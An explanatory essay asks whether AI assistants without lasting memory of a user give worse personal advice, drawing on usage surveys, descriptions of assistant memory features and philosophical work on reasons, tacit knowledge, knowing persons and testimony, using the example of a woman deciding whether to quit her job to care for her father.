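# What an AI advisor loses without a lasting relationship to the person advised

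## What an advisor needs to know, and what an AI assistant remembers

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or says. People use assistants to draft letters and write software, and to make decisions about work, health, money and family. Traditionally, people took such decisions to someone who already knew them, such as a parent, an old friend or the family doctor. An assistant may have only the message itself to go on. Does advice suffer when the advisor has no lasting relationship with the person asking, and if so, what is missing? Part of that question is philosophical, and experiments can settle some of the rest.

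The advice at issue is *normative advice*, meaning advice about what a particular person ought to do. It differs from information, which concerns how things are, such as how quickly Parkinson's disease usually advances or what a pension pays to someone who stops contributing at 52. It also differs from instruction, which explains how to carry out a decision the person has already made, such as how to word a letter of resignation. The boundaries blur in practice, so someone who asks how much notice she has to give may really be asking whether to leave her job. The distinction still matters because the same information can serve two neighbours equally well while the right advice for one is wrong for the other. An advisor therefore needs to know about the world and also about the person, and the dispute is over how much knowledge of the person is needed and what kind.

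### How many people ask

Most usage figures do not separate advice from information. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* classifies 49 percent of ChatGPT messages in June 2025 as "asking", a category that includes both.

The closest match to normative advice comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, randomly sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier then selected conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives, excluding requests for objective information or general opinions. It selected roughly 38,000 conversations, or 6 percent. Of these, 27 percent were about health and wellness, 26 percent about careers, 12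 percent about relationships and 11 percent about personal finance. The sample covers users of only one product, and the classifier will have misclassified some conversations.

Six percent of conversations can still involve many people, since someone who asks an assistant about spreadsheets every day may ask about her marriage twice a year. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) cite consumer surveys and usage data in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* suggesting that up to 20 percent of users regularly ask for personal advice. In their trial with 2,302 UK residents, three quarters of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reported two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice.

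Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that about half use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 20 percent of adults get medical advice from chatbots and 10 percent get emotional support or advice. People still turn to human advisors much more often for financial guidance. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports that 18 percent of US adults who had looked for it in the past year used AI tools, while 35 percent went to family and 32 percent went to a professional.

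For some users, though, the realistic alternative to an assistant that knows little about them may be no advisor at all. HealthDay (2026) reports a survey in which 14 percent of recent users of AI for health information said they could not pay for a doctor's visit, and YouGov found that 13 percent of Americans have told a chatbot about a problem or secret they had told nobody else.

### One case and four kinds of fact

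Suppose a woman of 52 asks an assistant whether she should leave her job to care for her father. She is not a typical user, since Gottfried and colleagues found that most Americans between 50 and 64 never use a chatbot. But her situation is common. In an earlier study of Claude, Anthropic noted that people who want interpersonal advice are often in transition, such as working out their next career move. An advisor could learn the facts relevant to her question in different ways, depending on the fact.

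She volunteers some of what an advisor needs to know. Her father is 83, lives alone an hour away and fell in his kitchen in October. She has worked in the same office for nineteen years and is worn out. She has chosen facts that seem to her to matter, and perhaps ones that favour the answer she hopes for.

She mentions other things if asked. She has savings for about fourteen months. Her employer once gave a colleague six months of unpaid leave. Her brother could pay for some help at home, and nobody has yet asked her father whether he wants her there all day. None of this is secret or hard to put into words, but she didn't think to type it. A stranger with ten minutes and the right questions can learn facts like these as well as a friend of thirty years knows them. The financial planner Bobbi Rebell's complaint to The Commercial Record (2026) that AI "doesn't really know your life" therefore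 has less force for such facts.

Other facts show only over time. She has talked of resigning every winter for four years and dropped the idea each spring. She uses a particular flat voice when she says she is fine but is not. She and her father get on warmly by telephone and quarrel by the third day of any visit. She could report some of this if asked exactly the right question, but each fact is a pattern across many occasions, and an advisor who has seen only one occasion cannot tell whether tonight's message is typical of her.

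Finally, there are things she does not know about herself. The office may be the one place where she feels competent, and she might miss that more than the salary. Or perhaps she has wanted to leave for years and feels allowed to now that her father has had a fall. An old friend might see either of these before she does. But nobody knows how she would bear the third year of full-time care, so even the best-informed advisor is partly guessing.

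A fact can move from one kind to another. A good interviewer may draw out a pattern that the person advised had never noticed, and a diary would let a stranger read what a friend took years to observe. Much of the disagreement is about how far such transfers can go.

### Records and relationships

Health care researchers have terms for this, because patients move and doctors retire. A review of studies of family doctors, *Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations* (Engström, André and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes at least three aspects of continuity. *Informational continuity* is access to data on a patient's earlier care and personal circumstances. *Management continuity* is timely care that follows guidelines. *Relational continuity* is an ongoing relationship between patient and doctor, through which the doctor gradually comes to know the patient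 as a person. One study cited in the review found that a patient needed eight consultations with the same doctor to have an even chance of feeling that the working relationship was "deep".

Informational and relational continuity both bear on the woman's question. Management continuity matters a great deal to someone with diabetes who attends three clinics, but she is not receiving treatment that several services have to coordinate. The first two are easy to confuse because they usually occur together. A doctor who has seen a patient for fifteen years generally has the notes as well. But a locum who opens a complete file on a first visit has the information without the relationship, and a neighbour may have a relationship with the woman while knowing very little of what a file would hold.

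One thing the neighbour has and the locum lacks is a sense of what is normal for her. Engström and colleagues observe that doctors who have seen a patient repeatedly can likewise compare the patient's present state with how that patient normally looks and behaves. Relational continuity also runs in both directions, because the patient comes to know the doctor and learns how seriously to take a raised eyebrow. An assistant that keeps text about its users offers at least some informational continuity. Whether it offers any relational continuity is much less clear, and depends partly on how its memory works.

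### How a model without memory comes to have one

Assistants run on large language models, and a language model by itself retains nothing from one use to the next. Training fixes a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, and ordinary use does not alter them. When a message comes in, the model takes the text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for each possible next token:

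$$P(\text{token}_{t+1} \mid \text{tokens}_{\le t},\ \theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the reply is complete. The output therefore depends on the weights, the text of the prompt and the sampling procedure, as Bertina and Shakeri (2026) point out in *Irresponsible Counselors*. The exchange with the woman does not change the model.

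Within a single conversation, the model appears to remember what was said because the application sends it the conversation so far along with each new message. The most text the model can take in at once is called its *context window*. If the user opens a new conversation, the model no longer receives the earlier text and starts from the new message alone. An assistant that works only in this way is a *stateless assistant*.

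*Persistent memory* works around the problem without changing the model. Separate software stores text about the user from past conversations and adds some of it to the prompt in later ones, so the model reads it along with the new question. Bertina and Shakeri therefore attribute the impression of a stable partner who remembers to "the surrounding infrastructure and product design". Companies produce this text in three main ways, which they often combine.

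The simplest form of memory is a list of saved notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT got one in April 2024. It wrote notes during conversations, usually on a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. It tended not to record anything without a cue. The notes also went out of date, so ChatGPT might still suggest restaurants in Singapore after the trip.

A second method is to search past chats. When a question seems to call for it, the software searches stored conversations for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This can recover a detail that nobody thought to note at the time. If the woman had asked the assistant about resigning in three successive winters, a search might bring up all three conversations with their dates, which would show the pattern. It would miss any winter when she didn't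 raise the subject with the assistant, and it might not find every conversation in which she did.

The third is a summarised profile. A background process condenses many conversations into a description of the user, which the assistant receives with later questions. OpenAI calls its version "dreaming", added it in April 2025 and rebuilt ChatGPT's memory around it in 2026. The process also revises entries as time passes, so a planned trip is later recorded as a past one.

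In one of OpenAI's demonstrations of such memory, a user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, the model produces a long generic shopping list. With memory, it names a part that fits the user's camera. This is *personalisation*, fitting an answer to facts about the user, and it clearly improves the answer. But people will give this kind of fact if asked, and the model without memory could have asked which camera the user had. OpenAI evaluated whether the system carried facts forward, respected preferences and kept up with the passage of time. Those are tests of recall and relevance. It would take a different sort of experiment to find out whether remembered facts improve advice about what someone ought to do.

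### What the main assistants keep in late 2026

The table below is based on the companies' own help pages and announcements, mainly Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, and Microsoft's privacy page for Copilot.

| Assistant | Default | What users can see and change | How to switch it off |
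|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | On for personal plans; sensitive topics off | Every stored topic, to edit or delete | Pause, reset, turn off for one chat, or use an incognito chat |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI gives none for personal accounts | A summary and saved memories, to correct or delete | Turn memory off, or use an unpersonalised temporary chat |
| Gemini | On for past chats; links to Gmail and other Google services are optional | Saved facts and past chats, to view or delete | Turn off in settings or for one chat |
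| Copilot, personal accounts | Microsoft gives none | A summary on request; users can add or delete items | Turn off personalisation and memory |

Memory is no longer limited to paying customers. Google began extending Gemini's use of past chats to free users around the world in February 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026). Claude's free plan includes memory, although searching past chats still requires a paid plan. Microsoft tells administrators that the control that permits memory in the workplace version of Copilot is on by default.

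Claude's default memory settings are poorly suited to a question like the woman's. Claude does not store sensitive information, such as details about her health, unless she opts in. Anthropic has also designed it to save nothing from a conversation in which it has consulted her linked bank accounts. There are good privacy reasons for both rules, but they mean that an assistant may remember her job title and formatting preferences without remembering the depression she went through two years ago or the state of her savings.

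Users also can't always see what shaped an answer. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details the assistant can still use, and that the list of sources under a reply may be incomplete. Deleting information can also take more than one step. Deleting a ChatGPT chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. A Gemini user who wants to erase a fact that came from a connected app has to delete the chats that contain it and also disconnect the app. Google explains that either step alone leaves a copy Gemini can still access.

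All this text is portable. Google lets people who switch to Gemini paste in a summary their old assistant wrote about them or upload their whole chat history as a ZIP file. Unlike a friendship, a person's informational continuity can thus move from one company to another in an afternoon.

### Four positions

Whether anything of value stays behind in such a move depends on what good advice requires. One view is that it requires knowledge of the person that only years of contact provide. Much of this is *tacit knowledge*, which its holder can use but cannot fully put into words or pass on in a file. Another view is that trust matters more than knowledge of the woman's past, so she needs an advisor whom she has reason to rely on and who will answer for the advice. A third view is that an advisor needs only enough information, and that anything a friend knows that is relevant to her decision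 could in principle be written down and given to someone else. There is also a case for asking a stranger, who may tell her what her friends will not because a stranger has no stake in her choice and no settled picture of her to protect.

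## The case that good advice needs knowledge gained over years

People who think an advisor has to know them well seldom offer a theory of why. They say that a sister or an old colleague knows what they are like. There is an argument behind the remark, though, and it has four steps:

1. What a person ought to do depends partly on her own motives, history and character.
2. She cannot fully report these.
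3. What she cannot report shows only in repeated dealings with her.
4. So an advisor who has had no such dealings lacks some of what good advice needs.

The conclusion is modest, since an advisor needs more than knowledge of the person, and a shrewd stranger might still advise her better than a foolish friend. It also follows only if the same facts figure in every step of the argument, so they must both matter to the decision and be hard for her to tell an advisor. The woman wondering whether to leave her job to care for her father has spent nineteen years in one office, which bears on her decision, but she can type that in a few seconds. She would find it harder to describe the flat voice she uses when she is not fine, but that may not affect the decision. The fact that best fits the argument is her habit of planning to resign every winter and dropping the plan in spring, which plainly matters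 and which she may never have noticed.

### Reasons that depend on the person

The English philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Internal and External Reasons* (1981), argued that a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve some motive of hers. Her *motivational set* includes her desires, ways of judging things, patterns of emotional reaction, loyalties and projects, many of which may be unselfish. Her reasons are roughly those she could reach by reasoning soundly from that set with correct information. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. The man thinks he has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, but he is wrong. In *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame*, Williams later summed up his view, "rather roughly", as the claim that there are only reasons of this internal kind.

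The first step of the argument goes a little further than Williams did. He was writing about having *a* reason, and someone can have a reason to do something even when stronger reasons rule it out. He also declined to assume that "there is a reason for her to resign" means the same as "she ought to resign". Still, if all her reasons depend on her motives, it is hard to see how what she ought to do could be independent of them.

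Asarnow (2019), in *Internal Reasons and the Boy Who Cried Wolf*, reconstructs an argument from Williams and the philosopher Kate Manne about what people do when they think in the "if I were you" mode. An advisor who says "if I were you" to the woman takes over her aims and loyalties, corrects her factual mistakes, and reasons from there, rather than reporting what someone with the advisor's own temperament and savings would do. Williams and Manne think that talk of reasons is especially suited to this kind of thinking, and they infer that a person's reasons depend on her own goals and values. On that account, an advisor who cannot tell what her aims are has nothing to reason from, and will probably assume she has the aims most people have.

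Asarnow doubts the inference because it requires the advisor to correct a person's false beliefs about facts but leave her beliefs about value alone. He finds this difference hard to justify without some disputed theory of value or knowledge. Suppose the woman thinks that her savings will last three years, and also that a good daughter gives up her job when her father has a fall. Her savings will last only about fourteen months, and any advisor would tell her so. If the advisor may also correct her belief about what a good daughter does, some of the advice no longer starts from her outlook, and an advisor can give that part without knowing her outlook well.

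Many philosophers hold that some reasons apply to everyone. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) explains that, for Kant, knowing that an act is right is enough to give someone a reason to do it. In Asarnow's example, Philippa is robbing a bank and realises that she can succeed only by shooting the guard. Shooting would serve her aims, so Williams has to accept that she has a reason to shoot. Most people would think that an advisor who was there should tell her not to, whatever her aims are.

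If Kant is right about such cases, only some advice depends on the person's motives. An advisor needs no history with the woman to tell her that she must not take money from her father's account without asking him, or lie to her employer about why she wants leave. Knowing the person also matters little where nearly everyone shares the motive. Williams discusses a patient who needs medicine but insists that he has no interest in his health. People who tell him that he has a reason to take it may be assuming that at some level he must want to be well, and they will rarely be wrong. An advisor has more need to know the person when the options are all decent and bearable and people want different things from life, and a lot of advice is about such choices. Careers and relationships alone made up 38 percent of the conversations in which Anthropic found people asking Claude for personal guidance,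 and few of those can have depended on a moral prohibition.

In those cases, the first step doesn't depend on Williams's theory. Someone who believes that every daughter has a duty to a frail father must still work out how this daughter should carry it out. She and her father quarrel by the third day of any visit, so moving in with him might be a poor way of looking after him. Her temper is a circumstance, like the hour's drive to his house, that even a follower of Kant has to take into account.

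Williams's best-known example, however, is a problem for anyone who cites him to support taking advice from old friends and relatives. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family press him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, though he hates everything about military life. His family have presumably known him since he was born, but Williams remarks that they would not take back what they said if they learned that none of his motives led him towards the army. Years of contact may allow an advisor to reason from someone's own motives, but many relatives never do.

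### What she cannot say about herself

Williams also allows that people can be ignorant of their own reasons. They may be missing a fact, as the woman would be if she didn't know whether her father wants her there all day. They may also be unaware of one of their own motives, which an old friend may have noticed. Ignorance of motives is what matters for the second step.

But Williams adds a restriction that somewhat weakens the friend's position. A hidden motive gives her a reason only if the action could sensibly answer a question that the motive helps to raise. Otherwise it may explain what she does without giving her any reason to do it. Suppose she is drawn to nursing her father because she was abroad when her mother died. Looking after him might stand for something she can no longer do, but it would not accomplish it. A friend who spots this has usefully explained the pull she feels,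 but has not found a reason for her to resign.

In *Who Do You Think You Are?*, MacLachlan (2024) assumes that very few people are good at accurate and unbiased introspection. She argues that after a while a good friend may be better able than the person herself to explain an overreaction, a pattern of behaviour or a taste in lovers. Much of what the friend knows comes from having been there on a camping trip, on a bad day or during a stressful phone call, rather than from being told. Borrowing from the philosopher Laurence Thomas, MacLachlan compares examining oneself alone to practising a foreign language in a classroom, and learning about oneself from friends to talking with native speakers, who take the conversation in unexpected directions.

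This is a philosopher's description of friendship, and MacLachlan's main evidence is two short stories by Alice Munro. The claim that people miss *some* things about themselves that others can see is plausible, but the description doesn't indicate how often those things would change a decision.

Her essay also gives two warnings about relying on the views of family and friends. Families have seen a great deal of a person, but their memories of who she used to be can hide who she is now. Friends partly shape the person they observe. In Munro's "Differently", Georgia begins an affair, and MacLachlan suspects that she does it partly to be more like her friend Maya, who has had several. If Georgia had asked Maya for advice, Maya could have given a well-informed answer about what Georgia really wanted, but Maya had helped to create that wish.

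### Experience and tacit knowledge

To explain why learning these things takes years, defenders often turn to book six of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which is about *practical wisdom*, the ability to deliberate well about how to live. He holds that it deals with particulars as well as general truths. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, is less likely to improve anyone's health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. A person can be wrong about the general truth or the particular, by not knowing that heavy water is bad or by not seeing that the water in this cup is heavy. An advisor might likewise know that exhausted people should put off large decisions but not realise that the woman is exhausted.

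Aristotle says that particulars become familiar through experience, and that "it is length of time that gives experience". He says this is why the young can be excellent mathematicians but not, people think, practically wise. He compares grasping a particular situation to a kind of perception. He advises heeding experienced people's opinions even when they cannot prove them, because experience has given them an eye for such situations.

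All this is experience of life, though, and Aristotle does not say that a wise advisor must have spent years with the person who wants advice. A retired nurse who has cared for two parents of her own might have the eye he describes after half an hour with the woman. He also has a separate term, "understanding", for the ability to judge soundly what someone else says about practical matters, and he does not make it depend on knowing the speaker. To support the third step with Aristotle, a defender has to add that each person has particulars of her own, which even an experienced advisor must learn afresh. That seems truer of some people than of others. It also seems truer of whether the woman will stick to a decision than of whether full-time care will tire her out, since it tires most people.

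The other source for the third step is the idea of tacit knowledge, which comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. Haack (2019), in *Personal or Impersonal Knowledge?*, contrasts Polanyi's book *Personal Knowledge* with Karl Popper's *Objective Knowledge* and uses Polanyi's ideas to correct Popper, who gave the knower no role in the theory of knowledge. Polanyi's central observation, in his later book *The Tacit Dimension*, was that people know more than they can tell. Most people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd but cannot say how they do it. Similarly, the woman's friend may hear within a sentence that something is wrong but be unable to tell a stranger which feature of the voice to listen for.

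Polanyi noticed a complication in his own example. Police had begun to show witnesses large collections of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, and a witness who could not describe a face could choose the right parts and put together a reasonable likeness. Polanyi replied that the witness had still known more than he could tell beforehand. This is correct but does not help much with advice, where the important question is whether the knowledge comes out when someone provides the means. Here a good deal of it did. A question such as "Have you felt like this at the same time in other years?" might help the woman in the same way. The method is limited because someone has to prepare the pictures or questions in advance. An interviewer can prepare questions about patterns that many people share, but is less likely to ask about one that is peculiar to her.

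### Knowing a person and knowing facts about her

Some philosophers think that finding the right words would not fully solve the problem, because knowing a person is different in kind from knowing facts about her. In *Modes of Knowing* (2020), Eleonore Stump contrasts seeing the sadness in someone's face with learning from a reliable informant that the person is sad. Both observers learn that she is sad, but only the first knows her sadness directly, much as one sees a colour. Stump supports this with research on autism and on *mirror neurons*, brain cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action. She concedes that these cells cannot by themselves explain the knowledge of persons.

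She sets three conditions for a second-person experience of someone. The observer must be aware of the other as a person, the contact must not come through a third person's report, and the other must be conscious. An exchange of emails can meet these conditions, since machines may carry the contact. Spying can too, as when Polonius watches Hamlet from behind his screen. She requires no minimum length of time. If an assistant that exchanges messages with the woman fails to know her in this sense, the reason would have to be that it is not aware of her as a person, rather than that they communicate by text or have not known each other long. People disagree about whether an assistant has that awareness.

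Stump also concedes that, although no expository summary can convey what one person learns by meeting another, a story can convey some of it, because it lets the audience experience something of what it would have been like to be there. That part is lost when the story is reduced to a list of propositions. If she is right, the form of an assistant's memories may matter as well as their content. A retrieved conversation in which the woman complains about her manager and then defends him is closer to a story than an entry that reads "ambivalent about job".

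Benton, in *The Epistemology of Interpersonal Relations*, sets a stricter requirement for knowing someone. He separates three levels of involvement: learning about someone from what others say, learning by observing her, and dealing with her as a "you". At the third level, each party offers the other thoughts, words or feelings and attends to what comes back. Knowing someone personally requires this from both sides, so Polonius would not qualify. Benton also thinks, though he puts little weight on it, that nobody can know a person who does not know them in return. In one of his examples, someone chats online for weeks and begins to suspect that the other party is an AI bot. If a bot is not a person, as Benton supposes for the example, there was nobody there to know. On the same supposition, an assistant with a complete record of the woman's life would still not know her personally.

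Benton's own account gives some reason to doubt that this would make the AI's advice worse. He argues that knowing someone does not require knowing any particular truth about her. In his example, a man comes home from a war, opens a shop and gets to know a girl who buys sweets there, but neither ever learns that he is her father. He knows her, yet he lacks a fact that could matter enormously to any advice he gave her about her family.

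Benton thinks that through personal dealings friends come to share a "world", a term he takes from the philosopher Bonnie Talbert, and this seems more useful to an advisor. Talbert describes this shared world largely in terms of information. Benton also includes skills, feelings and a *perspective* on the friend, meaning a settled readiness to notice certain things about her, connect them and respond. Someone with this perspective knows which facts about her are important, where she is easily hurt, and when it would help to challenge her view of a situation. Two advisors could have the same file on the woman, but only one of them might see that the sentence about her brother was the one to ask about.

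### A listener who never meets her

Farkas (2023), in *The Lives of Others*, makes the most direct objection. Her title comes from a film in which an agent of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, listens in on a writer's most private conversations and comes to care about him, though they never exchange a word. Farkas argues that the agent learns what a friend in the room would have learned, and in the same way, since he can hear despair or joy in a voice through his equipment. In her view, meeting people gives us more data about their minds but no special way of getting it. She agrees that "knowing" someone in the personal sense requires meeting them, but she thinks the word then refers to a relationship, which is not strictly a kind of knowledge.

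If Farkas is right, the third step confuses the usual way of learning something with the only way. Defenders can reply that the agent had something to hear only because the writer was talking to people he trusted, and Farkas herself says it was important that those conversations took place. A friend can also ask, tease or object and see what happens, whereas an eavesdropper has to wait for somebody else to do it. In *Knowing Persons*, Matheson (2010) takes a position between Benton's and Farkas's, holding that what one person knows of another consists of propositions learned from what the other communicates, but that it transfers to third parties only within limits. A defender who agreed could give up the idea of a special kind of knowledge and still hold that much of what a friend knows stays with the friend.

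These replies show why relationships are such a good source of knowledge about people, but not that the advisor must be the one who has the relationship. Farkas's example, however, does not show that time is unnecessary, because the agent learned what he did by listening to one man at length. A more defensible third step would be that what the woman cannot report shows only across many occasions, so an advisor must either have been present for them or have a record detailed enough to substitute for being there. An assistant that has only tonight's message meets neither condition. How much of those occasions a record can preserve is an empirical question that the philosophical arguments do not settle.

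### What a defender would tell the woman

A friend of thirty years might tell her not to quit her job, because she has talked about quitting for the past four winters. The friend might suggest that she ask for the six months of unpaid leave her colleague got and decide in May. The friend might also advise her not to move in with her father, because they would soon quarrel, and suggest that she drive over twice a week and let her brother pay for help on the other days.

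A stateless assistant could arrive at much of this advice in another way. Unpaid leave appeals to almost anyone who is unsure, because it can be undone, and a sensible stranger would suggest it along with asking her father what he wants. Defenders of this position would accept that, but they would object if the assistant went on to tell her to resign or to stay. It has her stated goal but no way to tell whether that goal will last. It would be relying on what is usually true of people who write such messages, and she may be an exception.

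The friend's advantage is greatest in judging whether this winter is like the others. An assistant whose memory search finds the woman's earlier conversations can tell her that she has raised this before. The friend can also judge that she means it this time, because she has stopped complaining about the office and begun asking what a stairlift costs. The friend could explain some of the reasons for that judgement to anyone, but it may also rest on a change in her manner that the friend could not describe. The assistant's advice would lack that part even if its memory held every word she had ever typed.

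## The case that trust and responsibility matter more than knowledge

An old friend may judge that the woman really means to leave her job this time, partly because of a change in her manner that the friend could not describe. She cannot check this judgement, so it helps her only if she takes the friend's word for it. People who put trust ahead of knowledge think that those who need advice are normally in this position. However much an advisor knows about her, she still has to decide whether to believe the advisor, usually without being able to reproduce the advisor's reasoning. They also think it matters that the advisor will answer for the advice if it goes wrong.

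### When she may believe what someone tells her

Philosophers call it *testimony* when someone comes to believe something because another person says so. Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or a colleague's weekend comes this way. Philosophers disagree about what a hearer needs before she is justified in believing a speaker.

Elizabeth Fricker, a British philosopher, holds that a hearer needs positive reasons to think that the speaker is reliable on the occasion in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* adds that, on such views, those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. If a longtime friend says he has a new puppy, for example, the hearer can draw on the earlier times he told her about a new pet and she then saw it herself. The requirement is meant to prevent gullibility. Without it, a reader could justifiably believe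 a random blogger just because she had no reason for doubt.

The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady thinks that trust is the default, so a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has a reason not to. For example, a traveller in a foreign city asks a passer-by where her hotel is and is told that it is three blocks away. She seems entitled to believe this, though she knows nothing about the passer-by. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid explained such a default by people's natural disposition to tell the truth and to believe one another. Critics reply with a case in which aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. Whoever finds it has no specific reason to doubt the report, but it would be strange to believe it.

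On Fricker's view, a long relationship supplies the evidence that justifies belief. On Coady's view, the woman may believe a friend and a stranger alike at first, and the relationship mostly gives her reasons for doubt. She may know, for example, that this friend thinks nobody should work in an office, or gives gloomy advice in January. The two views therefore disagree less about old friends than about strangers, whom she may believe by default only on Coady's view.

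Even a follower of Coady might hesitate to give an AI assistant the same credit as the passer-by, because Reid's explanation was about people. A language model's tendency to produce true sentences comes from its training, and somebody has to find out how strong that tendency is and on which subjects. For someone who has never used an assistant, it is in some ways closer to the notebook. In practice, however, people do not seem to hesitate much, since most participants in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues said they had followed GPT-4o's advice.

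Long acquaintance does not guarantee that trust is safe, either. In a case from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, Wilma has known Fred for years as a highly reliable speaker. Fred tells her that Barney spent the day at a conference. He has made this up for his own reasons, which he has never done before, but Barney happens to have been there. Although Wilma's belief is true and she was not careless, Goldberg denies that she knows where Barney was. An old friend with a private reason for wanting the woman to stay in her job could mislead her in the same way.

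### What a track record can show

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. She cannot use her own opinions on the subject, because she has none that she trusts. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might have: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their past records. He thinks past records may be the best evidence.

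To judge an expert by her record, a novice needs to know which of the expert's earlier answers were right. Goldman argues that the novice can sometimes find out, because a statement that only experts can assess today may be one that anybody can assess later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see for themselves. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some special way of knowing, even if nobody else understands what it is.

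This applies only partly to advice. "You will be quarrelling with your father by Sunday" can be checked on Sunday, but "You ought to stay in your job" can't be checked in the same way, because someone who stays and is content still won't know how leaving would have turned out. The difficulty is greater for moral questions. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes Sarah McGrath's point that there is no independent check for identifying moral experts, because any proposed check is as controversial as the question itself.

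Personal records are also short. Suppose the friend has advised the woman on five large decisions and she now thinks that four of the five pieces of advice were good. If she began with no idea how reliable the friend was, and treated every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, her estimate after *k* good results in *n* cases should be

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2} = \frac{4+1}{5+2} \approx 0.71$$

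The 95 percent range around that estimate is about 0.36 to 0.96, so after thirty years of friendship she could not rule out that the friend's advice on large decisions was no better than a coin toss. She has also seen how the friend behaves in hundreds of smaller matters, such as keeping secrets, admitting mistakes and saying unwelcome things. That behaviour is good evidence about the friend's honesty, but weaker evidence about their judgement on giving up work at 52.

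A relationship helps more with another item on Goldman's list, since the woman will probably know what the people close to her stand to gain. Her brother, for example, could pay for help at home, but he would save money if she resigned. She may also know where they get their opinions. Goldman points out that someone who would repeat a leader's view whether it was right or wrong adds nothing to the evidence for it. If three relatives tell her that a daughter's place is with her father, but all three are just repeating the same aunt, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the aunt's own opinion.

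### Speakers who answer for what they say

So far, this report has treated the speaker as a source of evidence, like a thermometer with a known error rate. In *Getting told and being believed*, the philosopher Richard Moran (2005) objects that this leaves out what is distinctive about being told something. He distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement, and argues that a hearer who believes the speaker relies on an assurance the speaker has freely given.

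Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, explains such an assurance by treating telling as an invitation to trust. If a woman sees that a man needs to know the time and tells him it is noon, she can fairly feel slighted if he has no doubts about her watch but does not treat her telling him as any reason to believe it. She could not feel slighted in this way if he had merely overheard her telling somebody else. On this account, the difference is that when she tells him, she intends him to gain a right to believe what she says simply by recognising that intention. In return, she takes on part of the responsibility for his belief. If someone later challenges him, he can ask her for a reason, and if she has none, he can complain that she misled him.

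Hinchman's *Advising as Inviting to Trust* (2005) extends the idea to advice, where the speaker also has to take up a perspective of care for the other person. He argues that trusting advice is reasonable by default, as long as there is some evidence that the advisor's motives are not wholly selfish and no good evidence that the advisor is untrustworthy. But he does not think care can replace knowledge. He observes that parents of adult children often care enormously about them but cannot judge what is in their interest. And if he hardly knew someone but gave her advice that presumed an intimate familiarity with her daily rhythms, he says, she would need no further evidence that he was untrustworthy. A stranger can avoid this problem by giving only advice that relies on what a stranger could know, such as "Ask about unpaid leave before you resign" rather than "you'd be happier at home."

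The philosopher Annette Baier gave the best-known account of how trust differs from mere reliance. Kant took his walk so punctually that his neighbours could set their clocks by him. If he had overslept, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they relied on his habits, not his goodwill. In a passage quoted in Hinchman's *On the Risks of Resting Assured* (2017), Baier describes some trust as assurance that one's welfare is in good hands. Someone can also be betrayed without being disappointed. Hinchman's *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed* describes a person who does what she was trusted to do, but only because somebody forced her. Similarly, a friend who tells the woman to keep her job because he would miss their lunches has betrayed her, even if keeping it turns out to be the right decision.

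The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a well-known objection to these views, also from Lackey. A friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and a woman called Evelyn overhears. She judges testimony as well as you do and has the same background information about your friend. Only you received an assurance, but it is hard to see why your belief should be better justified than hers. If your friend is reliable, you both have good reason to think the shop is open, and if not, the assurance doesn't help.

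Hinchman (2012) replies in *Can Trust Itself Ground a Reason to Believe the Trusted?* that someone who trusts a speaker relies on the speaker's attitude towards her and towards her reliance on what the speaker says, while an eavesdropper does not. This difference is real, and the friend may well take more care over a sentence that the woman is going to act on. But Evelyn can infer that the friend is probably being careful, so she can benefit from that care too. The assurance view therefore does not seem to escape the objection as an account of what makes a belief likely to be true.

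Being answerable to the other person matters more when giving advice than when telling them opening hours. The woman can go back to the friend in March and say that the advice was bad, and the friend will owe her an explanation and probably some help. Evelyn can't do that. The prospect of that conversation gives the friend a reason to think harder now, though it doesn't give good judgment to someone who lacks it. Some doctors describe a similar sense of responsibility towards patients they expect to see again.

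### Whether to take anyone's word about what one ought to do

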